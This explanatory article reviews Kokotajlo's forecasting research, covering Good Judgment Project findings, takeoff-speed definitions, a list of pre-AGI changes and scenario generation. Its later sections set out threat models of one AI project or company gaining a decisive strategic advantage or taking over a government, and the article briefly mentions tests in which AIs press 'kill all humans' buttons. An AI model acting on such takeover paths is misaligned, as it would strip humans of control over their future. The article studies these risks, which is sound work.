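# Daniel Kokotajlo's research on AI forecasting and takeoff, 2019 to 2021

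## AI Impacts and the evidence on good forecasting, 2019

Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who forecasts the development of artificial intelligence (AI). He says he left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and later to OpenAI, and now directs the AI Futures Project. He did his writing from 2019 to 2021 while at AI Impacts and CLR.

AI Impacts is a small research group, co-founded by Katja Grace, that studies the likely effects of human-level AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London group, works to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Kokotajlo moved from AI Impacts to CLR in 2020. His *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* appeared on the AI Impacts blog on 18 June 2020, and CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* lists him among that year's hires. He wrote the forecasting review discussed below for AI Impacts, along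 with his list of changes that might precede advanced AI and his studies of historical precedents for takeoff. He wrote "Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds", "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" and "Taboo 'Outside View'" for CLR.

AI timelines are estimates of when developers will build a given level of advanced AI. Takeoff is AI's transition from small to overwhelming influence on the world, and "slow" and "fast" describe how long it takes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and competently perform all the tasks that humans do. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, explained that timelines and takeoff both matter because having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy, as is a transition that lasts a week from one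 that lasts a decade.

### The tournament and its scoring

In February 2019 Kokotajlo reviewed what the Good Judgment Project (GJP) had learned about making accurate predictions. He wrote a reference page for AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), and a longer companion post with the same title (Kokotajlo, 2019).

The GJP was a team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group assigned probabilities to hundreds of questions. Most questions were about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. A participant told Kokotajlo that the organisers excluded questions anyone could get right by choosing ones whose reasonable answers lay between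 10% and 90%.

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the GJP, which won. They recruited thousands of online volunteers, 83% of them men and 74% US citizens, with an average age of forty. Each year they identified the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, and put them in teams together the following year. The project combined the volunteers' forecasts into its official answers, giving more weight to the better forecasters, and then pushed the results closer to 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. The project also gave a training module to a random subset of volunteers, so that it could separate the effect of training from the traits of people who seek it out. The module took about an hour to read and covered probabilistic reasoning, common biases and the use of base rates.

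IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared distance between stated probabilities and outcomes; lower is better. The tournament's version counts the squared error on both "yes" and "no", so a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* scores 2(1 − *p*)² if the event happens and 2*p*² if it does not. Suppose the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. The expected score is then

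*p* × 2(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*) × 2*p*² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

A well-calibrated forecaster who is 80% confident has an expected score of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, roughly the middle of the field in the tournament. At 93% confidence the expected score is about 0.13, close to that of the best superforecasters. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 on yes/no questions. Poor calibration raises the score. If events that a forecaster puts at *f* actually happen a fraction *q* of the time, the expected score is 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 2(*f* − *q*)². A person who claims 93% confidence and is right 80% of the time therefore scores about 0.35, worse than the 0.32 they would get by claiming 80%.

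### Skill, training and two corrections

When Tetlock reports that one group did a certain percentage better than another, he appears to mean that its Brier score was lower by that percentage. Kokotajlo inferred this from one of the project's tables. On that reading, the main margins were as follows.

| Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|
| GJP over the control group, year 1 | 60% |
| GJP over the control group, year 2 | 78% |
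| GJP over its university-affiliated competitors | 30–70% |
| GJP over the intelligence community's prediction market | 25–30% |
| Superforecaster teams over prediction markets | 15–30% |

The intelligence community's market is the most impressive opponent here, since professional analysts with classified information traded on it. Most of these figures, though, are the winning team's own, taken from Tetlock's book and talks.

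Luck cannot explain much of the superforecasters' success. About 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's performance and the next year's was 0.65. The researchers also built a statistical model that predicted accuracy from traits such as intelligence and political knowledge, from circumstances such as training and teamwork, and from behaviour such as time spent deliberating. It had a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. Squaring either number gives about 0.4, so past scores or the model could each account for some two fifths of the variation between people. Kokotajlo suspected that the true predictability was higher, because unpaid volunteers fall ill, change jobs or stop reading the news. (The volunteers did in fact receive up to $250 a season, as he noted on the reference page, but regardless of accuracy.)

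Training lowered Brier scores by 6 to 11%, a large gain for an hour's reading, and the benefit appeared in all four years. But trained volunteers also made more forecasts per question, and revising a forecast as news comes in improves the score over the life of the question. Some of the gain may reflect this diligence. Kokotajlo raised this worry himself and concluded from the underlying study that training also had a direct effect.

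On the reference page he ranked fifteen correlates of good forecasting by importance and confidence combined. Past performance "in the same broad domain" came first, followed in order by making more predictions on the same question, deliberation time, working in teams and intelligence. He left out Tetlock's claim that "perpetual beta", a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself, predicts success about three times as strongly as intelligence. He had looked for the data behind the claim and a working definition of the term, but found neither.

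In the review, Kokotajlo originally wrote that superforecasters lost accuracy when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 0.05, and he took this as proof that they were making meaningful use of every percentage point. Readers pointed out the error, and he corrected the figure to 0.1. The corrected result still supports using numbers over words like "probably", but it cannot show that a superforecaster's 62% differs meaningfully from 64%. It doesn't rule out a difference either, since a statistical test could easily miss a small loss from finer rounding.

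The other doubt is about extremizing. An expert told Kokotajlo that more recent data made its success in the tournament look like a fluke. Moving a forecast from 80% to 90% improves its Brier score by 0.06 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.34 if it does not, so the change helps on average only if such events happen more than 85% of the time. A method like that can improve scores slightly for years before it worsens them badly. The AI Impacts page therefore calls extremizing controversial, and suggests that much of the aggregate's success may have come from giving good forecasters more weight.

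### How far to trust the outside view

Kokotajlo mostly discussed the outside view, or reference-class forecasting, which means estimating an event's probability from how often it happened in similar past cases. An inside view is a forecast based on the details and causes of the particular case. To predict whether a government will fall this year, a forecaster could take the outside view by counting how often comparable governments fall in a year, or the inside view by studying the prime minister's coalition.

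The tournament offered some direct evidence. The GJP asked trained volunteers to tag their explanations with the parts of the training they had used, and the volunteers tagged 69% of their explanations. "Comparison classes", the module's name for reference classes, was the only tag with a significant positive link to accuracy. Forecasts with this tag had an average Brier score of 0.17, against 0.26 for the next-best tag.

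Tetlock's earlier and much smaller tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003, produced similar evidence. Many of its experts did worse than chance, and all of them did worse than simple algorithms, such as extrapolating the trend in each case. Tetlock also found that "foxes", experts who drew on many small ideas and distrusted grand schemes, did better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

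The evidence from the tags is weaker than the gap between 0.17 and 0.26 suggests, because volunteers chose their own methods and then their own tags, without randomisation. Kokotajlo pointed out that the tag for post-mortem analysis went with poor accuracy, which the researchers attributed to people writing post-mortems after forecasts go wrong. A similar explanation could account for the success of comparison classes, because questions with a good reference class may be easier.

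The larger difficulty is that the tournament's questions were about geopolitics and mostly resolved within a year, whereas AI Impacts wanted to know about a new technology perhaps decades away. Tetlock wrote that expert accuracy in his earlier study fell toward chance five years out. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that the falling price of computer hardware would be fairly easy to predict and the appearance of new technologies very hard. However, people who did well on one kind of geopolitical question tended to do well on others, which suggested to Kokotajlo that the tournament had measured general truth-finding skills.

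Tetlock recommends combining the outside view with other methods. In Kokotajlo's summary, a forecaster first breaks the question into parts where that helps, then looks for reference classes for the parts and adjusts cautiously for the details of the case. The forecaster then seeks out other perspectives, repeats the process until it stops improving the forecast, and aggregates the results. Tetlock also saw some value in hedgehogs, whose detailed theories foxes can draw on, and in storytelling, in which a forecaster imagines a detailed future and judges its plausibility. Kokotajlo thought storytelling unpromising by itself, because people assign too much probability to vivid stories, though he used scenarios in his later work.

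He still concluded that AI Impacts should be "using the outside view far more than we would naturally be inclined". This recommendation was stronger than his own ranking implied, since he had ranked the outside view twelfth of fifteen.

### The turn against the term

Two years later, Kokotajlo quoted that sentence to take back its general message. *Taboo "Outside View"*, his June 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, opens with someone's remark that because no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff, understanding it requires the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because reference classes work best where there are many past cases, and there are none of AGI takeoff.

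He argued that the term had come to cover far too much. From memory of hundreds of conversations he listed what people called "the outside view":

- reference-class forecasting proper
- extrapolating a trend, such as growth in world output
- averaging several methods by intuition
- correcting for a suspected bias
- deferring to surveys, markets or conventional opinion
- distrusting a claim because it sounds weird
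- consulting a prior, even one that came from raw intuition
- Ajeya Cotra's 2020 timelines model, which estimates the computation needed for TAI partly by comparison with brains and evolution

Kokotajlo also listed Cotra's model among the things people called "the inside view", along with detailed causal models, subject expertise and deference to a few trusted people. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class.

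This mattered to him mainly because the research supported only the original practice, while the other practices benefited from its prestige. For example, someone who adds ten years to a forecast "on the outside view" because they believe there is a bias toward short timelines has picked the number by intuition and ignored any bias in the other direction. Tetlock's data doesn't support doing that. Kokotajlo also complained that people had turned Tetlock's advice into a recipe of taking some outside views, adding an inside view only if they were experts, and weighting them all by feel. He admitted that he had done this himself.

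He proposed permanently dropping both terms and naming the method actually used: reference class, analogy, trend extrapolation, deference, intuition, or, where accurate, "wild guess". He wrote that all of these methods, including suspicion of weird claims, had their proper uses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, predicted that people would switch to saying "reference-class forecasting" but still choose whichever class gave the answer they wanted. He proposed counting an argument as mere analogy when the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Kokotajlo added analogy to his list but kept to his own proposal, arguing that the phrase "reference class" at least prompts listeners to ask which class was chosen and why.

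Other critics thought the old term was worth keeping. One argued that most items on the list do have something in common, since they rely on statistics rather than a causal model of the case, and that people need reminding to reason this way. For example, some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached an insect's computing power, so human-level AI should follow soon after human-level computing power. The critic replied that clever observers had been announcing insect-level AI since at least 1990, which should have made people more suspicious of the argument. This is a fair use of a reference class, though the pace of AI progress since then has fit short timelines better than it has fit the views of people who discounted them.

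A later reviewer objected that the advice was too absolute, and this is the complaint that has lasted best. To "taboo" a word, in the sense Kokotajlo borrowed, is to stop using it for a while to work out what you meant by it, and the reviewer found the distinction too useful to give up permanently. He also reported that the slogan "taboo the outside view" tended to make conversations worse. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder version "very sensible" but stood by his own. He had heard from others that the slogan helped, and he asked for examples of the harm. Both had only anecdotes. Kokotajlo's diagnosis that the evidence for reference classes does not transfer to the rest of the list seems right, whether or not people should taboo the term.

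### How superforecasters have done on AI

In 2019 nobody could check whether skill at geopolitical questions carried over to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute later provided a test with its 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, in which superforecasters and subject specialists also answered short-term questions about AI. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, "especially superforecasters". Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (broad academic knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long passages).

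According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's results, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that came about, and domain experts 24.6%. Counting only events that happened makes any forecaster look worse, since even a well-calibrated one gives low odds to some things that occur. But a 9.7% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1.63, and a 24.6% forecast gets 1.14, both worse than the 0.5 for a 50% forecast. Superforecasters put 2.3% on AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. AI reached it in 2025.

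*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. The superforecasters finished with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts with 3%. The resolved questions cannot settle that dispute, but they remove one reason for siding with the superforecasters, which was that they were better forecasters and so would be better judges of AI.

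Superforecasters still forecast well in general. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* puts them ahead of every AI system on the overall leaderboard of ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting by AI, although its publisher, Good Judgment, grew out of the GJP and has an obvious interest in the matter. They seem to be weaker when the subject is AI. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's ranking, which put past performance in the *same* domain at the top, but it gives less support to his hope that the skills were general enough to carry over.

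## A list of changes that might come before AGI, 2020

In June 2020 Kokotajlo complained in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* that when people imagine AGI arriving, they by default picture the present world with AGI added, although "almost everyone agrees the world will likely be importantly different" by then. Such differences matter for planning. A plan to restrict AI by controlling the supply of chips, for example, depends on how many places will still be making them.

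Kokotajlo saw two remedies. People can reason so abstractly that their conclusions hold whatever happens before AGI, or they can list specific changes and check their reasoning against each one. He mostly reasoned abstractly, so he guessed that the second approach might bring some easy gains.

### The 47 entries

Kokotajlo looked for changes that were plausible and would probably matter for AI safety or policy. He brainstormed, asked other people for ideas, searched the web and checked existing lists, such as Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the projects of DARPA, a US military research agency. He then narrowed the list using quick guesses, keeping any entry he was unsure about. The list began as a research project, but he published it as a blog post because he considered it a "fun speculative brainstorm".

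The list has 47 entries, which he sorted into six loose categories afterwards.

| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | 8 | much better chips, stagnating chips, hardware overhang |
| Technical tools | 7 | persuasion tools, theorem provers, code completion |
| Human effectiveness | 8 | worse public reasoning, new addictions, global catastrophe |
| Attitudes toward AGI | 5 | public attention, investment, an alignment warning shot |
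| Precursors to AGI | 8 | brain scanning, weak AGI, automation of labour |
| Shifts in the balance of power | 11 | espionage, surveillance, a large war |

Each entry has codes for what it might affect: TML for timelines, TAS for technical AI safety, POL for policy and coordination, CHA for how chaotic the world is, and MIS for anything else. Chaos has its own code partly because a more chaotic world favours flexible plans over plans that rely on specific predictions.

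**Hardware overhang** (TML, TAS, POL) means that large amounts of computing hardware could switch to running powerful AI as soon as someone writes the software. Many copies of the first AGI could then run at once, and its influence could grow very quickly. The list also includes the opposite case, hardware underhang, in which researchers know how to build AGI but need, for example, expensive custom chips. They could not copy such a system instantly or quickly build a better one. The same software could therefore lead to a fast or slow takeoff, depending on how many suitable chips exist.

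**Manufacturing consolidation** (POL) was already under way in 2020, when all the hardware relevant to AI research depended on a handful of locations. Kokotajlo pointed out that one country or a few acting together could restrict AI research by controlling this hardware. The United States began to restrict chip exports to China in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes.

Code completion comes under **narrow AI for natural language processing** (TML, TAS, CHA). Kokotajlo wrote that software able to complete code as phones complete text messages "could multiply software engineering productivity". Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, although about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The effect on timelines is less clear. Google DeepMind reported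 no significant speed-up in its AI progress. However, the evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

**Persuasion tools** (POL, CHA, MIS) would steer people's opinions more reliably than current methods, even when the target has good evidence to the contrary. A group could use them to recruit spies among its enemies, and a government could use them to control its population. Public debate might also drift so far from reality that it could no longer support good policy.

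An **alignment warning shot** is a convincing real-world case of an AI pursuing something its developers did not intend. It could prompt more safety work and show which dangers are real, but these effects depend largely on whether people are convinced. In a scenario Kokotajlo wrote a year later, researchers contrive tests in which AIs press "kill all humans" buttons, but nobody is shocked, because other contrived tests produce the opposite behaviour. Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, told Kokotajlo that such confusing results, and arguments about them, were common in 2025.

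### The "Generate Future" button

Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, made a button to go with the list. In its simple form it works like this:

1. The user gives each entry a probability of happening, in a way that matters strategically, before advanced AGI. Every box starts at 0. Another button fills in Kokotajlo's own guesses, which took him a few seconds each and which he told readers not to take seriously.
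2. The program draws each entry separately, so an entry with probability 0.3 appears in about 30% of futures.
3. The user reads the resulting list and works out what kind of world would contain all of it.

The longer form covers five years at a time. The user enters probabilities for the next five years, generates a result and treats it as what happened, then revises the probabilities for the following five years and generates another result. Kokotajlo used a random number generator to decide whether AGI arrived in each year.

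He used a machine because he thought people usually start a scenario from some feature they care about, such as a slow takeoff or an AI takeover, and then invent earlier events to justify it. He also doubted that he could look down a list of probabilities and imagine a properly random outcome. Someone who puts 10% on each of thirty surprising events ought to expect about three of them, but may well imagine a future with none.

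People can therefore use the button to spot bad probabilities. Kokotajlo once decided his own were too high because the futures they produced were too crazy. This is a fair test, since the average number of events in a future equals the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related.

Kokotajlo admitted that the program ignores relations between events, even though these affect which events occur together. Suppose a user gives a 30% probability to "dramatically improved computing hardware", meaning progress at least as fast as Moore's Law (a doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years), and 30% to "stagnation in computing hardware progress". Both events then occur in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of futures, even though they conflict.

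He suggested that users redo any silly future or toss a coin between contradictory entries. Both methods distort the probabilities the user assigned. If two contradictory entries are each assigned 30%, both occur in 9% of draws, and each occurs without the other in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. Redoing the contradictory draws lowers each entry's probability to 0.21 / 0.91, or about 23%. Tossing a coin lowers it to 21% plus half of 9%, or 25.5%.

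Independent draws also make futures too similar. With 47 entries at 20% each, the average future has 9.4 events, and most have between 7 and 12. If a war makes economic collapse and regime change more likely, the real range should be wider, with more futures that have very few events and more that have very many. The five-year form helps because users can adjust for a war once it has happened, but draws within each period are still independent.

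### A generated future, 2020 to 2030

Kokotajlo wrote a scenario to fit six entries that the five-year version of the program drew for 2020 to 2025: much better hardware, prediction tools, an advantage for counterespionage, credible commitment mechanisms, worse public reasoning and automation of labour. In the scenario, Tesla finishes its self-driving software in 2021 and has legal robotaxis by 2023, and by 2025 about ten million Americans have lost driving jobs. AI systems trained on prediction markets begin to change politics, war and project management, and learn to spot intruders on computer networks. Most Americans get their news from social media full of propaganda and clickbait.

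He then rolled dice, which put AGI in 2029, and drew nine entries for 2025 to 2030. In the resulting scenario, job losses produce a strong movement to ban or restrict AI, and concern about AI safety becomes a partisan cause. After a study finds that Teslas are slightly more likely to run over black or Hispanic people, politicians demand explanations and researchers make real progress on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system. Three corporations in two locations make most of the world's AI hardware. AI tools design better chips, which run better tools, and in 2029 developers use these tools to produce a system that meets the criteria for AGI. The system quickly surpasses humans, and its owner has a four-month lead over the nearest rival. Kokotajlo ended the scenario in 2030, unsure who would end up in control.

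He adjusted the second set of probabilities knowing that AGI would come in 2029. This is legitimate in principle, since later events are evidence about earlier ones. But it also let the ending influence the events before it, a habit he had built the button to avoid.

The scenario had robotaxis arriving too early and replacing far too many jobs. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. If a full-time driver gives fifty rides a week, that replaces about ten thousand drivers, a thousandth of the scenario's figure for 2025. Investment in AI hardware did soar, but Collier observed that the chip shortage had got worse and that nearly all the new factories were late.

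Interpretability has advanced less than in the story. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks. The company already runs monitors based on interpretability research, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Public hostility to AI is the closest match. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. The following month, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. But according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers...* (November 2026), opponents were concerned about utility bills, water use and air pollution, whereas Kokotajlo had imagined hostility over lost jobs.

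These hits and misses do not amount to a forecasting record. A Brier score needs stated probabilities, and a draw contains none: an entry may appear because Kokotajlo gave it 80%, or because he gave it 10% and it happened to come up. Scoring the draws as firm predictions would also penalise a perfect forecaster. If an event's true probability is *p* and the user enters exactly *p*, the draw disagrees with reality with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Each disagreement scores 2 under the tournament's rule, so the expected score is

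2 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*),

twice the 2*p*(1 − *p*) for stating the probability itself. The numbers he entered could be scored, but his write-up lists only the results of the draws.

### From random draws to best guesses

In August 2021, Kokotajlo, by then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 looks like*, again working forwards in time but without the random draws. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and so on, each time choosing the most plausible continuation he could think of. In the story, hype about chatbots grows in 2022 and 2023, systems in 2025 improve by running longer before they answer, and useful AI assistants appear in 2026. Because these were his best guesses, others could grade them. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) counts 19 of 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 as right, 9 as partly right and 7 as wrong. The fully correct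 share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition and included some vague claims, such as "The hype is building". Other claims were specific, and the grader thought the prediction of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was among the most impressive. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had probably been wrong about a flood of AI propaganda and had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. In 2025 he and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used a very similar method for AI 2027, a scenario that continues to superhuman AI. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

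Every detail added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely. If each of twenty steps is 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all twenty happen is only 12%. Kokotajlo accepts this weakness and calls scenarios a complement to ordinary forecasting. He thinks that writing out each step can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed, and can raise new questions. For instance, he only began to wonder what chatbots would say about their feelings when his story reached the point where millions of people were asking them.

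### Does the world change first?

A reader pointed out that the 2020 list had no entry for progress in algorithms, which might cut the data and computation needed to train an AI by orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo replied that he had considered something similar but had thought it too closely tied to timelines. He agreed to add it, but his list at AI Impacts still had no such entry in July 2026.

The omission was large. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Chips that doubled in performance per dollar every two years would account for only a 1.4-fold fall each year. Better algorithms and training presumably explain much of the rest.

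Another reader questioned the premise and expected the world at the time of AGI to look much as it does now. Kokotajlo conceded that he might have been overconfident and had generalised from the people he had talked to. He added that he set a fairly low bar for what counted as strategically relevant. A bar that low makes the premise likely to hold. If each of the 47 entries had an independent 5% chance of happening, there would be a 91% chance of at least one happening.

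He has since moved toward the reader's view. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expected AI companies to automate their own research before other work, so most people would still be doing their jobs in much the same way when superintelligence appeared inside those companies.

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues against planning around such a future. It describes three paths. In one, AI has modest effects until it suddenly begins to improve itself very fast. In another, it first transforms the economy, and in the third, it first changes how people find information and make decisions. The order matters because early changes affect who holds power and what tools people have when later ones arrive. On the first path, preparing to automate safety research is especially urgent, while on the third it makes more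 sense to plan for ambitious coordination that is impossible today.

Forethought doubts the first path because current AI already seems nearly able to cause large changes, and because technology rarely advances in big jumps. Kokotajlo would have to reply that if AI can take over AI research soon enough, other industries will have little time to adopt it before superintelligence arrives.

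## How to judge the speed of an AI takeoff, 2019 to 2020

The faster an AI takeoff is, the less time other industries have to adopt AI before superintelligence arrives. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring this speed by gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output. He called a takeoff slow if GWP finishes doubling over a four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling would similarly come before a two-year doubling.

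Even a slow takeoff would be drastic by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, whereas one growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for one lasting months or years, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days, so much of what Christiano called slow is moderate in Bostrom's terms.

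Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of the other large effects of powerful AI, including military advantages. He also expected that some years before AI could make the economy grow by 100% a year, weaker AI would make it grow by perhaps 50%. Kokotajlo later rejected output as an indicator of those effects, but he began by checking whether past growth fitted Christiano's pattern.

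### Doublings of world output since 10,000 BC

Kokotajlo was the corresponding author of AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). For each date, the researchers found how many years, *n*, output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that took 4*n* years or less and ended before the *n*-year doubling began. A case with no such earlier doubling would be a precedent for a fast takeoff. The researchers used Wikipedia's table of gross world product, which comes mostly from the economist J. Bradford DeLong's 1998 estimates.

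They found two apparent precedents. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 BC to 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 BC to 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of agriculture, and there is no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less.

The records before 10,000 BC are so sparse that the researchers checked the second case by extrapolation. Near the end of that earlier period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and a doubling required growth of $1.8 billion. At a constant rate this would have taken

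15,000 × (1.8 / 0.6) = 45,000 years,

well over the limit of 24,000. If growth had been speeding up, it would have taken longer still.

The years after 1300 narrowly fail to qualify as another precedent. Output doubled in about 300 years, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the later growth counts as a slow takeoff. Part of that growth was recovery, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300. The Industrial Revolution also counts as a slow takeoff, on a longer timescale, so it is not on the list either.

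The two precedents come from the least reliable part of the data. Estimates of world output in 4000 BC depend heavily on guesses about population. The data points are also so far apart that output could have doubled and fallen back between two of them without the data showing it, and a single such episode could remove a precedent. In May 2020 AI Impacts added a note that the spreadsheet behind the calculation was "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there after the page's last update that September. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that a fast takeoff would be unprecedented, but it can't show how likely one is.

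### How smooth progress can produce a jump

The same group also looked for sudden jumps in particular technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated substantially in April 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 and was improving by 2 units a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. The 200-unit gain is 100 years of progress in five years, or a 95-year discontinuity.

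The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which were equal to more than a hundred. In many cases, the previous trend was too unclear for a departure from it to mean much. The researchers judged that only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that was clearly outside the previous trend. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

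About a third of the trends contained at least one of these clear, large jumps. But the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to have them, so they treated the frequency as a loose upper limit. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 had no discontinuity of even ten years of progress.

Some of the jumps came from steady improvement in something else. Grace (2020) explained in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years before 1919, but could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight then averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners.

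World output could jump for a similar reason, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. AI might improve steadily but have little effect on total output until it makes up a large part of the economy. Suppose output from AI, *A*, multiplies by *g* each year, while the rest of the economy, *R*, grows by 3%. The first one-year doubling begins when

*gA* + 1.03*R* = 2(*A* + *R*), or *A* = 0.97*R* / (*g* − 2).

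If AI output triples every year, *A* is by then nearly as large as *R*, and total output has already more than doubled in the previous four years, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If AI output quadruples every year, *A* is only about half of *R*, and total output has grown by about two thirds in those four years, so the takeoff is fast, even though AI output has grown at a constant rate.

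### Could one group take over during a slow takeoff?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even in a slow takeoff, a single AI project could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to take over the world. Many people had thought a slow takeoff would prevent this. Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of about thirty years had probably been enough for such an advantage. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

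He later described a serious mistake in this argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had assumed that a company could keep a three-year lead while progress accelerated. But suppose the field produces 100 ideas a year and the company has 300 secret ideas, which give it a three-year lead. Once the field produces 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. The company would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead, which is hard if most progress happens elsewhere and everyone can use it.

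Kokotajlo concluded that a strong force works against any one group gaining a decisive advantage when many groups contribute to progress. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. He also imagined a company taking over a government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than by fighting it.

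His historical examples of small groups taking control of large ones came from "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover" (2020). He was answering the argument that a group needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over, and so must either start out very powerful or grow much faster than everyone else. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec Empire in two years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three had better technology than their opponents, but Kokotajlo thought they owed much of their success to experience and cunning, including the use of local allies.

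The main objection is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox devastated the Aztecs during the war, and Pizarro reached an Inca Empire that an epidemic and a civil war had probably already weakened. Disease cannot explain Afonso's victories, since people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same infections, but he captured ports, not whole empires. Kokotajlo accepted that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. All three cases are also famous successes, so they don't show how often such expeditions failed.

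### The AI-induced point of no return

By late 2020 Kokotajlo cared less about when AI could take over than about when people would lose the chance to prevent it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020), he defined the AI-induced point of no return as the time after which people concerned about AI risk can no longer do much to reduce it. He had repeatedly explained the idea in conversations about careers. Someone whose plan takes fifteen years to produce results needs to know whether it will do so before that point, which could come years before any AI controls a government.

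He gave three examples. In one, a laboratory keeps a superhuman AI contained, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon deploy their own. In another, weaker AIs are making so much money that slowing them down is politically impossible, while safety research lags behind. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that governments and AI developers won't take the risks seriously. He added that the loss of influence might be gradual and might even have begun.

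### The case against GDP

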